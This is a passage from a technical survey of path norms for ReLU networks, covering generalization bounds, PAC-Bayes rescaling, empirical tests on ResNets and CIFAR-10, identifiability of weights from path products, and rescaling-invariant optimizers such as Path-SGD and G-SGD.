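plus a small term for the chance that the bound fails. The dependence on depth is polynomial, compared with 2^L in the 2015 bound, but ζ brings some dependence on the width back in. Theisen and colleagues asked whether a peeling argument could remove it. The later proof by Gonon and colleagues does so for the L1 path norm, and also covers several outputs.

Path sampling can also weight each path by the size of its input coordinate in the training set. Paths that start at a pixel that is blank in every training image then contribute nothing.

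Theisen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 600, 400 and 200 units to perfect training accuracy, then sampled a million paths from each. The network for digit images has about 376 billion paths in total.

| Training data | Test accuracy, full network | Training accuracy, sampled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | about 98% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 60% | 80% |
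| CIFAR-10 with random labels | about 10% | 40% |

The networks that generalized better were easier to approximate, and their margins were larger relative to their path norms. The most informative comparison is between the two CIFAR-10 networks, because only the labels differ. Still, three networks can show only that the measure ranks clear-cut cases correctly, not that the bound is close to the actual error.

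### The basis-path norm

Path products depend on one another, so a norm that sums them all counts some information repeatedly. In the running example, the four paths through a1 have products 6, −2, −3 and 1, and the last follows from the others because (−2) · (−3) / 6 = 1. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines a norm using only a set of basis paths, whose products determine all the others through multiplication and division.

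Some basis paths appear only in numerators, like −2 and −3 here, and others only in denominators, like 6. A large numerator can make other paths large, and so can a small denominator. The norm penalizes both:

φ = the largest of |p| over the numerator paths and |log |p|| over the denominator paths.

For networks of width H with φ at most γ (here a limit on the norm, not a margin), the bound on the generalization error is proportional to

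√( Φ(γ) · (4H)^(L−1) / m ), where

Φ(γ) = (H · e^(2γ) + (D − 1) · H · γ²) · (1 + (H − 1) · γ² · e^(2γ))^(L−2).

The proof uses γ to bound each path product, then sums the squares to get Φ(γ). It substitutes Φ(γ) into an earlier bound by Neyshabur and colleagues for the L2 path norm. Φ(γ) is never smaller than the squared L2 path norm, so using the L2 path norm directly would always give an equal or better bound. The factor (4H)^(L−1) also remains, and with H = 100 and L = 4, it alone multiplies the bound by 8,000.

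Another problem is that the logarithm makes φ large when a denominator path has a small product. If the product is one millionth, φ is at least 13.8 and e^(2φ) is at least 10¹², even if the network computes a simple function.

The case for the basis-path norm therefore rests on experiments. Zheng and colleagues varied width, depth and the share of random labels. They report that the basis-path norm followed the gap between training and test error more consistently than the path norm did, especially in larger networks. A measure can rank networks well even when the bound based on it is far too large, but the theorem does little to explain why the basis-path norm would rank them well.

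### PAC-Bayes bounds that respect rescaling

*What Survives of Path Norms?* (2026) argues that path norms alone are too pessimistic to give useful numerical bounds, and that their lasting contribution is the path-lifting behind them. One of its examples is recent work on PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern a random network instead of the worst one in a set.

A PAC-Bayes bound starts with a probability distribution P over weights, the prior, fixed before seeing the data. After training, choose a second distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. The bound limits the average error of networks drawn from Q. The cost of learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero when Q = P and grows as Q moves away from P. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a constant t > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

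average test loss ≤ average training loss + t/(8m) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / t.

With the best t, the last two terms add up to √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (2m)). Dividing a large divergence by four therefore roughly halves the bound on the gap.

The divergence can change when the weights are rescaled, even if the function stays the same. For example, suppose the network is v · max(0, ux) and P gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose Q also gives each weight a normal distribution, but centred on its trained value, with a standard deviation equal to that value's absolute value. The divergence is then about 10.2 for the weights (3, 2) and about nine million for (3,000, 0.002), although both networks compute 6 · max(0, x).

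Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, replace the weights with their path products and signs. Together these determine the function, so the usual proof goes through. Applying the same map to two random quantities can never increase the divergence between their distributions, so the new bound is at least as good as the old one. More precisely,

KL of the path products and signs
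≤ smallest KL after random rescalings
≤ smallest KL after fixed rescalings
≤ KL(Q‖P).

A rescaling can be fixed, using the same factors for all weights drawn from a distribution, or random, where the factors can differ for each draw. Any of the four quantities gives a valid bound.

The smallest of the four divergences, that of the path products and signs, is too hard to compute for practical networks. A product of normally distributed weights is not normally distributed, and the divergence between distributions of such products rarely has a formula. Paths that share edges also have dependent products, so the divergence does not split into one term per path. The best random rescaling is also hard to compute, and Rouchouse and colleagues leave open whether its divergence would match that of the path products and signs.

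The best fixed rescaling, however, is easy to find. With a normal prior centred on zero, the divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of the scaling factors, so it has a single minimum. The algorithm of Rouchouse and colleagues adjusts one hidden unit at a time, using an exact formula for its best factor, and provably converges to this minimum. In a layered network, it can update all the odd-numbered layers at once and then all the even-numbered ones. In the two-weight example, both starting points lead to weights of √6 each and a divergence of about 9.2.

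They tested the method on MNIST networks with between 25,000 and 1.5 million parameters and on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with about 5.2 million. The MNIST networks had test accuracies between 95.8% and 98.1%, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 86%. Rescaling typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 1, where they give no information about an error rate, to below 1.

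These guarantees apply to networks with random noise in their weights, not to the trained network. The computed bounds use only rescaled weights, not path products or path norms. The theory uses the path-lifting to show that an even smaller divergence would give a valid bound, but it does not show how much smaller that divergence is for a real network.

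## Tests of path norms on trained networks

Researchers have tested both the size of the path-norm bound and how well path norms rank networks by generalization. The bound could be far too large to be useful even if networks with smaller path norms did generalize better. In these tests, the bound is too large by an enormous factor, and the rankings are better than chance but unreliable.

### The size of the bound on ImageNet

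Gonon and colleagues evaluated their own theorem on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the cross-entropy loss, the expected generalization error is at most

4 · √2 · B · C · r / √m,

where r, B and m are the L1 path norm, the largest absolute input value and the number of training images, as before. The factor √2 limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and C depends on the network's shape. ResNet-18 has a depth of 18, one kind of max pooling over groups of nine values, 224 · 224 · 3 = 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs. With one more input for the biases,

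C = √(18 · log 45 + log(2.5 · 150,529 · 1,000)) ≈ √(68.5 + 19.7) ≈ 9.4.

Since B = 2.64 and m = 1,268,355, the bound is about 0.125 · r.

ResNets typically reach a training loss between 1 and 2 on ImageNet, so a bound on the gap must be around 1 or less to be informative. That requires a path norm of about 8 or less, which Gonon and colleagues round to 10. Their sharper treatment of max pooling raises the limit only to about 12.

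The measured L1 path norm r of a standard pretrained ResNet-18 is 1.3 × 10³⁰, which makes the bound about 1.6 × 10²⁹. The version for error rates divides r by a margin γ. The largest margin on any training image is about 30, and a larger γ makes the bound exceed 1 whatever the path norm is. The ratio r/γ is therefore at least 4 × 10²⁸, and it too would have to be about 10 or less for the bound to be informative.

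| Network | L1 path norm | L2 path norm | L4 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-34 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-50 | overflow | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-101 | overflow | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-152 | overflow | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

"Overflow" means the calculation exceeded the range of 32-bit arithmetic. The L4 path norm is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the path products.

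The L1 norm is huge because it adds up the absolute values of a very large number of tiny path products, so products of opposite sign can't cancel. For N paths, the L1 norm is at most √N times the L2 norm, so ResNet-18 must have at least (1.3 × 10³⁰ / 250)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁵⁵ paths on images of this size. The average absolute path product is then at most 5 × 10⁻²⁶.

Gonon and colleagues propose replacing the worst case with the average activity of paths, which would probably not close the gap. A path through ResNet-18 passes at most 17 ReLUs. If each were on half the time, independently of the others, counting only active paths would reduce the norm by a factor of at most 2¹⁷, or about 130,000, which is five of the 29 orders of magnitude. Correcting for the single max-pooling layer would reduce it by at most another factor of nine.

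They also propose looking for bounds based on the L2 or L4 norm, whose values are much smaller. But Neyshabur and colleagues showed that a bound based on the L2 norm of a deeper network must also depend on the network's width. The small values in the table are therefore not enough to guarantee a small bound.

### Pruned networks

Setting one weight to zero removes every path through it, so a sparse network might have a much smaller path norm. To test this, Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 90 passes through the data. They then removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each convolutional layer and the smallest 10% in the last layer, reset the remaining weights to their values after the fifth pass, and trained the network again. They repeated this procedure 19 times.

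The L1 path norm fell from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷, losing between half and one order of magnitude per pruning round. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the dense one. After 19 rounds, with about 1.4% of the convolutional weights left, it was less accurate but still far better than guessing.

So good accuracy on ImageNet does not require a path norm of 10³⁰, but even the sparsest network has a bound of about 10¹⁶. If the path norm kept falling at the experiment's average rate, reaching 10 would take more than 20 further rounds and leave fewer than one convolutional weight in 10,000. These results also come from a single run. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether training with a path-norm penalty could produce a network that is both accurate and covered by an informative bound.

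ResNet-18 was also trained on fractions of the images, from 1/2 down to 1/32. Its L1 path norm showed no clear trend with the amount of data.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested how well more than 40 measures rank networks by their generalization error. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, and their main analysis covers 2,187 trained on CIFAR-10. These networks combine three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss could not predict the ranking.

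They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation τ. This is the share of network pairs in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalization error, minus the share in which it has the smaller error. A τ of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 is the average for a random ranking, and −1 means a reversed ranking. They also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

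The table compares the path norm with the product of the layers' spectral norms and the product of their Frobenius norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

| Setting that varies | Path norm | Product of spectral norms | Product of Frobenius norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.25 | −0.46 | 0.44 |
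| Dropout | 0.27 | −0.72 | −0.20 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | −0.72 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.93 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Optimizer | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Weight decay | 0.34 | −0.14 | 0.73 |
| Width | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Average of the seven | 0.31 | −0.48 | 0.12 |
| All networks together | 0.37 | −0.56 | −0.30 |

The path norm is the only one of the three with a positive correlation in every row, but its dropout entry is doubtful because the paper's appendix gives −0.19 for dropout and nearly the same overall values. A τ of 0.37 means that the path norm orders about 69% of pairs correctly.

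Much of this success comes from depth. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would reach a τ of 0.36 over all networks, almost the same as the path norm. But that measure would average only 0.11 over the seven settings, so the path norm does contain information besides depth. Without depth, the path norm averages 0.21 over the remaining six settings, which means it puts about 60% of pairs in the right order.

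Deeper networks generalized better in this study, but the products of layer norms grew with each added layer, so they predict the effect of depth very poorly. A simple correction for the Frobenius norms is to take the product of the squared norms to the power of one over the depth, then multiply by the depth. This raises the correlation over all networks to 0.42 and the average over the seven settings to 0.38, both higher than the path norm's values. The same correction leaves the spectral norms with a negative average. The path norm's advantage over products of layer norms therefore depends on which layer norm is used and how the product is corrected for depth.

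The best measures in the study are based on sharpness, or how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss. One of them reached 0.48 over all networks and averaged 0.52 over the seven settings.

### When averages hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging. They argued that a theory that explains generalization should not predict the wrong direction whenever someone makes a particular change to the network. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset, using ten random starts for each, and tested 24 measures. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

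They compared pairs of combinations that differ in one setting, such as depth 2 against depth 3, and discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise. For each measure, they recorded how often it wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalization error. Each of the 24 measures, including the path norm, was wrong on every random start for at least one pair of combinations.

The path norm still did well on average, as it had for Jiang and colleagues, but the results for depth were very different. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth varied. On SVHN, the path norm predicted every change of depth correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues examined a different measure in detail and traced almost all its failures on depth to CIFAR-10, where their smaller networks overfitted heavily. They also point out that most networks in the earlier study used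 dropout and theirs did not, and that the two studies used different ranges of settings. The near-perfect 0.93 for depth therefore does not carry over even to similar networks trained on the same dataset.

Both studies used the L2 path norm, whereas the theorem evaluated on ImageNet uses the L1 path norm. The correlations in these studies are evidence that path products are related to generalization, but they do not directly test the quantity in the bound.

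### Later tests

*The φ Curve* (2025) compares four norms in networks with one hidden layer and finds the path norm the most suitable measure of capacity. It also computes the path norm from squared weights. Because the networks have only one hidden layer, the results cannot show how the measure behaves with depth.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how much the path norm changes when small changes to training barely affect the test error. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

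| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | stays near 0.1, with no steady direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, which makes generalization worse. As this share grew, the path norm moved in opposite directions with Adam learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, falling slowly with SGD and rising with Adam.

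Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should depend on the optimizer, because different optimizers can find different functions. But they expect a useful measure to change little when the test error changes little. Stability alone is not enough, since the number of parameters is perfectly stable in their tests because it does not depend on training.

They attribute part of the problem to normalization layers, which cancel changes in the scale of the weights before them. With a suitable schedule of learning rates and weight decay, the weights can grow without limit while the network computes the same function at every step. This freedom to change scale is separate from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. Jiang and colleagues largely removed it by folding each normalization layer into the weights before it, which divides those weights by the measured scale of the signals,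 and that scale grows along with the weights. But networks trained with different optimizers can differ in more than scale, so folding may not remove the differences in the table.

Papers also differ in what they call a path norm, so comparing their results requires checking the definition. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the name "path.norm" for the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms. That sum is the logarithm of the product of the layer norms, so results for it are not evidence about path norms.

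### Can any bound of this kind explain generalization?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raise a more general objection in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. The Rademacher bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning that they limit the largest gap between training and test error over a set of networks, such as all those with a path norm of at most r. Choosing a smaller set can tighten the bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter construct linear classifiers and neural networks for which it remains loose even with the best possible set.

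The examples include only classifiers that gradient descent produces and whose test error is below some small ε. Even for this set, a two-sided uniform convergence bound, which limits the gap between training and test error in both directions, gives a guarantee larger than 1 − ε. This is useless because an error rate can never exceed 1.

This is possible because the bound must cover every classifier in the set on the same sample. Suppose that for almost any sample, the set contains a classifier that gets nearly all of that sample wrong. The largest gap is then close to 1, even though each classifier does well on most new data and on the sample used to train it.

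One defence of uniform convergence is the classical theorem that a classification or regression problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence can still fail to explain the success of deep learning. Learnability is a demanding property of a whole learning problem, while the puzzle in deep learning is why a particular algorithm works on a particular distribution of data.

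A better reply comes from Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), which notes that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent includes explicit regularization, such as weight decay. The same caveat would apply to training with a path-norm penalty. Gonon and colleagues used weight decay in their pruning experiments, so the negative result does not rule out a uniform bound that works for networks like theirs. Still, the result means that a smaller path norm or a sharper proof is not guaranteed to be enough.

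Another common reply is that bounds don't have to be numerically tight to identify what generalization depends on. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this as a reason to test rankings, but point out that many bounds also get these dependencies wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter had found bounds that grow with the size of the training set while the generalization error shrinks. Dziugaite and colleagues saw the same with products of Frobenius norms in some shallow, narrow networks.

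### Is the representation worth more than the norm?

The 2026 perspective paper *What Survives of Path Norms?* acknowledges that path-norm bounds on generalization error and Lipschitz constants are often several orders of magnitude too large. It argues that the path-lifting is more valuable than the norm because theorists can use it, together with the path activations, to study many questions once the rescaling symmetry is removed. These include optimization, pruning, PAC-Bayes bounds, identifiability (how far a function determines the weights) and quantities that stay constant during training.

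The ImageNet measurements support part of this argument. The norm does not depend on the signs of the path products or on which paths are active, so it does not reflect the cancellation that keeps a real network's outputs moderate. But the path-lifting has 10⁵⁵ entries, so it is useful in practice only through properties that researchers can compute without listing the paths.

Rouchouse and colleagues' PAC-Bayes experiments are the clearest numerical success on the list, but the computed improvement came from rescaling the weights, not from path products. The experiments are good evidence for taking the rescaling symmetry into account, but much weaker evidence that path products are the best way to do it.

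The ranking studies also suggest that invariance to rescaling does not make a norm a good predictor, though it removes one source of meaningless variation. The path norm is invariant under every rescaling of the hidden units, but it ranked the networks of Jiang and colleagues less well than the depth-corrected product of Frobenius norms, which lacks this invariance. Zhang and Louis recommend measures that do not depend on how the layers are scaled. The path norm is such a measure, yet it still varied by orders of magnitude in their tests.

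The case for using paths is stronger where a proof needs coordinates that don't change under rescaling. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* uses such coordinates to bound how much a change in the weights can alter the output. Training methods such as *Path-conditioned training* should be compared with simpler ways of balancing the weights, because those also remove the arbitrary choice of scale.

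## Path products as coordinates, and training methods built on them

Rescaling does not change path products, so they are natural coordinates for describing a ReLU network in place of its weights. However, they cannot vary independently.

### Relations among path products

In the running example, a path through a1 takes one of two ways in and one of two ways out. Its product is the weight on the way in times the product of the weights on the way out.

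| | Out through b1 (3) | Out through b2 (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| In from x1 (2) | 6 | −2 |
| In from x2 (−1) | −3 | 1 |

This is a multiplication table, so its diagonals have equal products (6 · 1 = (−2) · (−3)). The paths through a2 satisfy a similar relation, (−3) · (−2) = (−2) · (−3). The eight path products therefore have six degrees of freedom, which equals the number of weights (ten) minus the number of hidden units (four).

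The same count holds for any graph. Verbockhaven uses a matrix with one row per path and one column per weight, with an entry of 1 if the path uses the weight and 0 otherwise. If no weight is zero, multiplying this matrix by the logarithms of the absolute weights gives the logarithms of the absolute path products. The matrix's rank is therefore the number of independent directions in which the path products can change.

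Verbockhaven finds the rank by turning hidden units into outputs one at a time, starting with the last in an order that follows the edges. Every path through this unit uses one incoming edge and one outgoing edge, so the columns for its incoming edges have the same sum as those for its outgoing edges. One outgoing column is therefore redundant. Removing it and treating the unit as an output leaves a network with one fewer weight and one fewer hidden unit, and Verbockhaven shows that the rank stays the same. Once no hidden units remain, the rank equals the number of remaining weights, so it is the original number of weights minus the original number of hidden units.

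The formula predates this 2026 proof. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) stated it in *G-SGD* for layered networks and for convolutional networks, where feature maps take the place of hidden units. Verbockhaven credits the first proof for general graphs to Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*. They used a theorem from graph theory, which Verbockhaven replaces with the elementary induction above.

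Without biases, the digit network of Glorot and colleagues has 2,794,000 weights and 3,000 hidden units, so its path products have 2,791,000 degrees of freedom. Removing the rescaling symmetry reduces the dimension by only about 0.1%.

### From path products back to weights

Path products can determine the weights only up to rescaling, and they do not always determine their signs. Stock and Gribonval prove that the path products and the signs of the weights together determine the weights up to rescaling if every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. The condition is necessary because if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, every path product through it is zero whatever its incoming weights are.

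### From the function to path products

In the running example, the slopes in the different regions determine all eight path products. Where only a2 and b2 are on, the slopes are (−2, −2), the products of the two paths through a2 and b2. Switching on a1 changes the slopes to (−4, −1), so the paths through a1 and b2 have products −2 and 1. Where a1, b1 and b2 are on, the slopes are (4, −2). Subtracting the products for a1 and b2 leaves 6 and −3 for the paths through a1 and b1. The region with every unit on then gives −3 and −3 for the paths through a2 and b1.

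This calculation assumes that we know which units are on in each region. Someone who can only observe the function has to infer that too, and sometimes more than one answer fits. For example,

max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 1

for every x. The output bias is 0 on the left and −1 on the right, so neither rescaling nor reordering the hidden units can turn one network into the other.

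For networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval give an exact criterion. Some bounded set of inputs determines the weights, up to rescaling and reordering, if and only if two conditions hold:

- No two hidden units are *twins*, meaning that their incoming weights and biases are proportional.
- The network is *irreducible*, meaning that no group of hidden units has slopes that would cancel if all of them were on.

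The example above fails the second condition, because its two units on the left contribute slopes of −1 and 1 when on. Twins can cause a worse failure. The network max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) + t computes x for every t, so the corner shared by its two units can move anywhere along the line without changing the function. In the irreducibility example, by contrast, the two sets of weights are far apart, and any small change to either one, other than a rescaling, changes the function.

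With more layers, these two conditions are no longer enough. In the running example, suppose the weight from a2 to b1 is 1 instead of −1. Then b1 receives a1 + a2 and b2 receives a1 + 2a2. Neither sum can be negative, so the second layer's ReLUs have no effect and the output is 3(a1 + a2) − (a1 + 2a2) = 2a1 + a2. If we then raise this weight to 1.1 and the weight from a2 to b2 to 2.3, the function stays the same, but two path products rise from 3 to 3.3. This network has no twins and is irreducible, but its path products can still change continuously without affecting the function.

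Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, ask whether the outputs on a given finite sample determine the weights of a deep network locally, up to rescaling. For almost any set of weights, small enough changes leave the gates on the sample fixed, so the outputs are locally linear in the path products. The vectors of path products that fit the outputs form a flat space, while the vectors that actual weights can produce form a curved surface, because the path products are related to one another. The sample determines the weights locally if and only if the current network's path products are the only point in their neighborhood where the flat space and the surface meet. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use this to derive a necessary condition and a nearly matching sufficient condition, both of which a computer can check with backpropagation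 and matrix ranks.

The running example has six degrees of freedom and one output, so fewer than six inputs are never enough. More inputs don't help if they all lie in one region, because they reveal only that region's two slopes. One use for such tests, according to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, is model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs.

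*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that if the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units, some open set of weights is identifiable from the function. The function can then vary in as many independent directions as the path products can, which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, not weights. The paper also constructs an open set of weights for which no unit can be removed but the function still does not determine the weights, even up to rescaling.

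### Gradient descent and the choice of scaling

The network v · max(0, ux) shows how strongly gradient descent depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose x = 1 and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output. The gradient is then v with respect to u, and u with respect to v. The table shows one gradient descent step, with step size 0.01, from three pairs of weights with path product uv = 6.

| Starting weights (u, v) | Path product after one step |
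|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 5.87 |
| (6, 1) | 5.63 |
| (3,000, 0.002) | about −90,000 |

To first order, the product falls by 0.01 · (u² + v²), and this sum of squares depends on the scaling. In the last row, the gradient for the tiny weight is 3,000, so the weight changes from 0.002 to about −30.

In a larger network, the *path kernel* takes the place of u² + v². If J is the matrix of derivatives of the path products with respect to the weights, the path kernel is P = JJᵀ. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps,

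dΦ/dt = −P · (gradient of the loss with respect to Φ).

Rescaling changes P but not Φ or the gradient on the right, so the choice of scale affects training only through P.

### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow keeps a record of the initial scaling. Rescaling a hidden unit does not change the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the scaling factor is zero. At a factor of 1, this gives

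Σ w · ∂L/∂w over incoming weights = Σ w · ∂L/∂w over outgoing weights,

with the unit's bias counted as an incoming weight. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at the rate −∂L/∂w, so the sums of squares on the two sides change at the same rate. Their difference,

(sum of squared incoming weights) − (sum of squared outgoing weights),

therefore stays constant for every hidden unit throughout training. In the running example, the differences are 3 for a1, −3 for a2, −7 for b1 and 4 for b2. With finite steps they drift, but often slowly. The step from (3, 2) in the table changes the difference u² − v² from 5 to 4.9995. Weight decay breaks the conservation law and shrinks each difference towards zero.

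These laws were already known. Marcotte and colleagues prove that no other independent quantity is conserved for every dataset and loss, provided the network is layered, has at least two units in every layer, and has at most one weight or bias equal to zero. Earlier work had proved this for networks with one hidden layer and checked it numerically for deeper ones.

If no weight is zero, the path products and the conserved differences together determine the weights locally. In the running example, the path products have six degrees of freedom and there are four conserved differences, which matches the total of ten weights. Since the differences never change during training, P depends only on the current path products and the initial differences. Training therefore follows an equation whose only variables are the path products, with the initial differences as constants.

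In the two-weight network, let z = uv and λ = u² − v². Then u² + v² = √(λ² + 4z²), so while the unit is on,

dz/dt = −√(λ² + 4z²) · (derivative of the loss with respect to z).

For the weights (3, 2), λ is 5 and the square root is 13. For (6, 1), λ is 35 and the square root is 37. These square roots equal the sums of the squared weights, which set the speed of training, but we can calculate them without knowing the individual weights.

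The equation keeps the same form only while no unit switches on or off for any training example, because a switch makes the loss a different function of the path products. The result applies to gradient flow, not to training with large steps, momentum or Adam.

Other coordinates do not always work this well. In a linear network with two layers of weights, the natural coordinate is the product of the two matrices, which has far fewer entries than the path-lifting. Marcotte and colleagues show that, for a network written as UVᵀ, this product generally follows an equation of its own only if training starts where UᵀU − VᵀV is a multiple of the identity matrix. They prove that this condition is necessary when both matrices have full rank and the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output layers. The same difficulty arises for attention layers if the coordinates are products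 of their weight matrices.

### Path-SGD

Ordinary gradient descent can be seen as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the current weights. Neyshabur and colleagues measure closeness by the change in path products instead. At each step, they would like to choose the weights w that minimize

η · (gradient · w) + ½ · ‖Φ(w) − Φ(current weights)‖²,

where η is the step size. Solving this for all weights at once is too hard, so Path-SGD solves it for each weight as if the others stayed fixed. The result is ordinary gradient descent with a separate divisor for each weight:

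new weight = old weight − η · gradient / γ.

The divisor γ is a sum over all paths through the weight's edge. Each path contributes the square of the product of its other weights. In the running example, two paths use the edge from a1 to b1. The products of their other weights are 2 · 3 = 6 and (−1) · 3 = −3, so γ = 36 + 9 = 45.

The algorithm finds every divisor without listing paths:

1. Compute the gradient with backpropagation as usual.
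2. Run the forward pass that computes the squared L2 path norm, and keep its value at every unit. For a1 this is 5.
3. Run the same calculation backwards from the outputs. For b1 this gives 3² = 9.
4. For each edge, multiply the forward value at its start by the backward value at its end, here 5 · 9 = 45, and divide the gradient by the result.

The extra work is about the same as adding one example to each batch.

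Rescaling now makes no difference. At the input (3, 1), the derivative of the output with respect to the a1-to-b1 weight is 5 · 3 = 15, and dividing by γ = 45 gives a step of 1/3. If we multiply a1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the a1-to-b1 weight falls from 1 to 0.1, its derivative rises to 150 and γ rises to 4,500. The step is then 1/30, which is still a third of the weight. In the two-weight network, a Path-SGD step takes the product from 6 to about 5.98 from all three starting points. This is twice the intended change of 0.01, because each weight's update is computed as if the other weight were fixed.

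Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with SGD and AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The networks had two hidden layers of 4,000 units. In half of the comparisons without dropout, they first rescaled randomly chosen hidden units by random factors. SGD and AdaGrad did much worse after this rescaling, often with errors beyond the plotted range, while Path-SGD's curves did not change.

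That result follows from the invariance proof, and few people would deliberately start from such weights. The comparison from ordinary, balanced weights is more useful. In it, Path-SGD often reached a given loss sooner and sometimes had considerably lower test error, although SGD was slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, Path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST. The results are learning curves for fairly shallow networks, so they give little evidence about very deep ones. Neyshabur and colleagues also note that Path-SGD ignores which paths are active and how they depend on one another, and that another rescaling-invariant method might work better.

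### Gradient descent on basis paths

Meng and colleagues address the dependence between paths directly. Their method, G-SGD, runs gradient descent on the products of a set of basis paths, which determine the products of all other paths.

To find a basis, they first choose some *skeleton* weights, so that every hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing skeleton weight. In the running example, these can be the weights along x1 → a1 → b1 → y and x2 → a2 → b2 → y. The basis consists of all paths with at most one weight outside the skeleton. Six of the eight paths qualify, matching the six degrees of freedom. The two relations among path products determine the values of the other two, x2 → a1 → b2 → y and x1 → a2 → b1 → y.

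Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights by backpropagation.
2. Use the chain rule in reverse to find the gradient with respect to the basis path products. This is cheap because each weight outside the skeleton lies on only one basis path.
3. Take a gradient step on the basis path products.
4. Find weights that give the new products, keeping one skeleton weight per hidden unit fixed at its initial value.

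In the running example, step 4 could fix the four skeleton weights after the first layer. The six new path products then determine the other six weights. In the two-weight network, G-SGD takes the product from 6 to exactly 5.99, whatever the starting scale.

Meng and colleagues trained 34-layer image classifiers with and without skip connections and averaged the results over five runs. In the network with skip connections, they applied the method only within each block.

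| Network | Data | Test error, SGD | Test error, G-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without skip connections | CIFAR-10 | 7.76% | 7.00% |
| Without skip connections | CIFAR-100 | 36.41% | 30.74% |
| With skip connections | CIFAR-10 | 7.13% | 6.66% |
| With skip connections | CIFAR-100 | 28.60% | 27.74% |

G-SGD did better in all four cases, but by less than one percentage point in three of them. It also outperformed Path-SGD in smaller fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

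It is less clear that removing the symmetry explains the gains. On Fashion-MNIST, G-SGD's advantage over SGD shrank as the hidden layers grew wider. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the falling ratio of hidden units to weights, which is the share of directions that rescaling makes redundant. But wider networks are also easier to train, which could narrow the gap by itself. Rescaling doesn't affect G-SGD's updates, but the partly arbitrary choice of which paths form the basis does, because gradient descent gives different results in different coordinates.

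### Choosing a better scale before training

*Path-conditioned training* rescales the network once, before training starts, and does not change the optimizer. Its method, PathCond, searches for the rescaling that brings the path kernel P as close as possible to a multiple of the identity matrix. If P were exactly a multiple of the identity, ordinary gradient flow on the weights would act like gradient flow on the path products.

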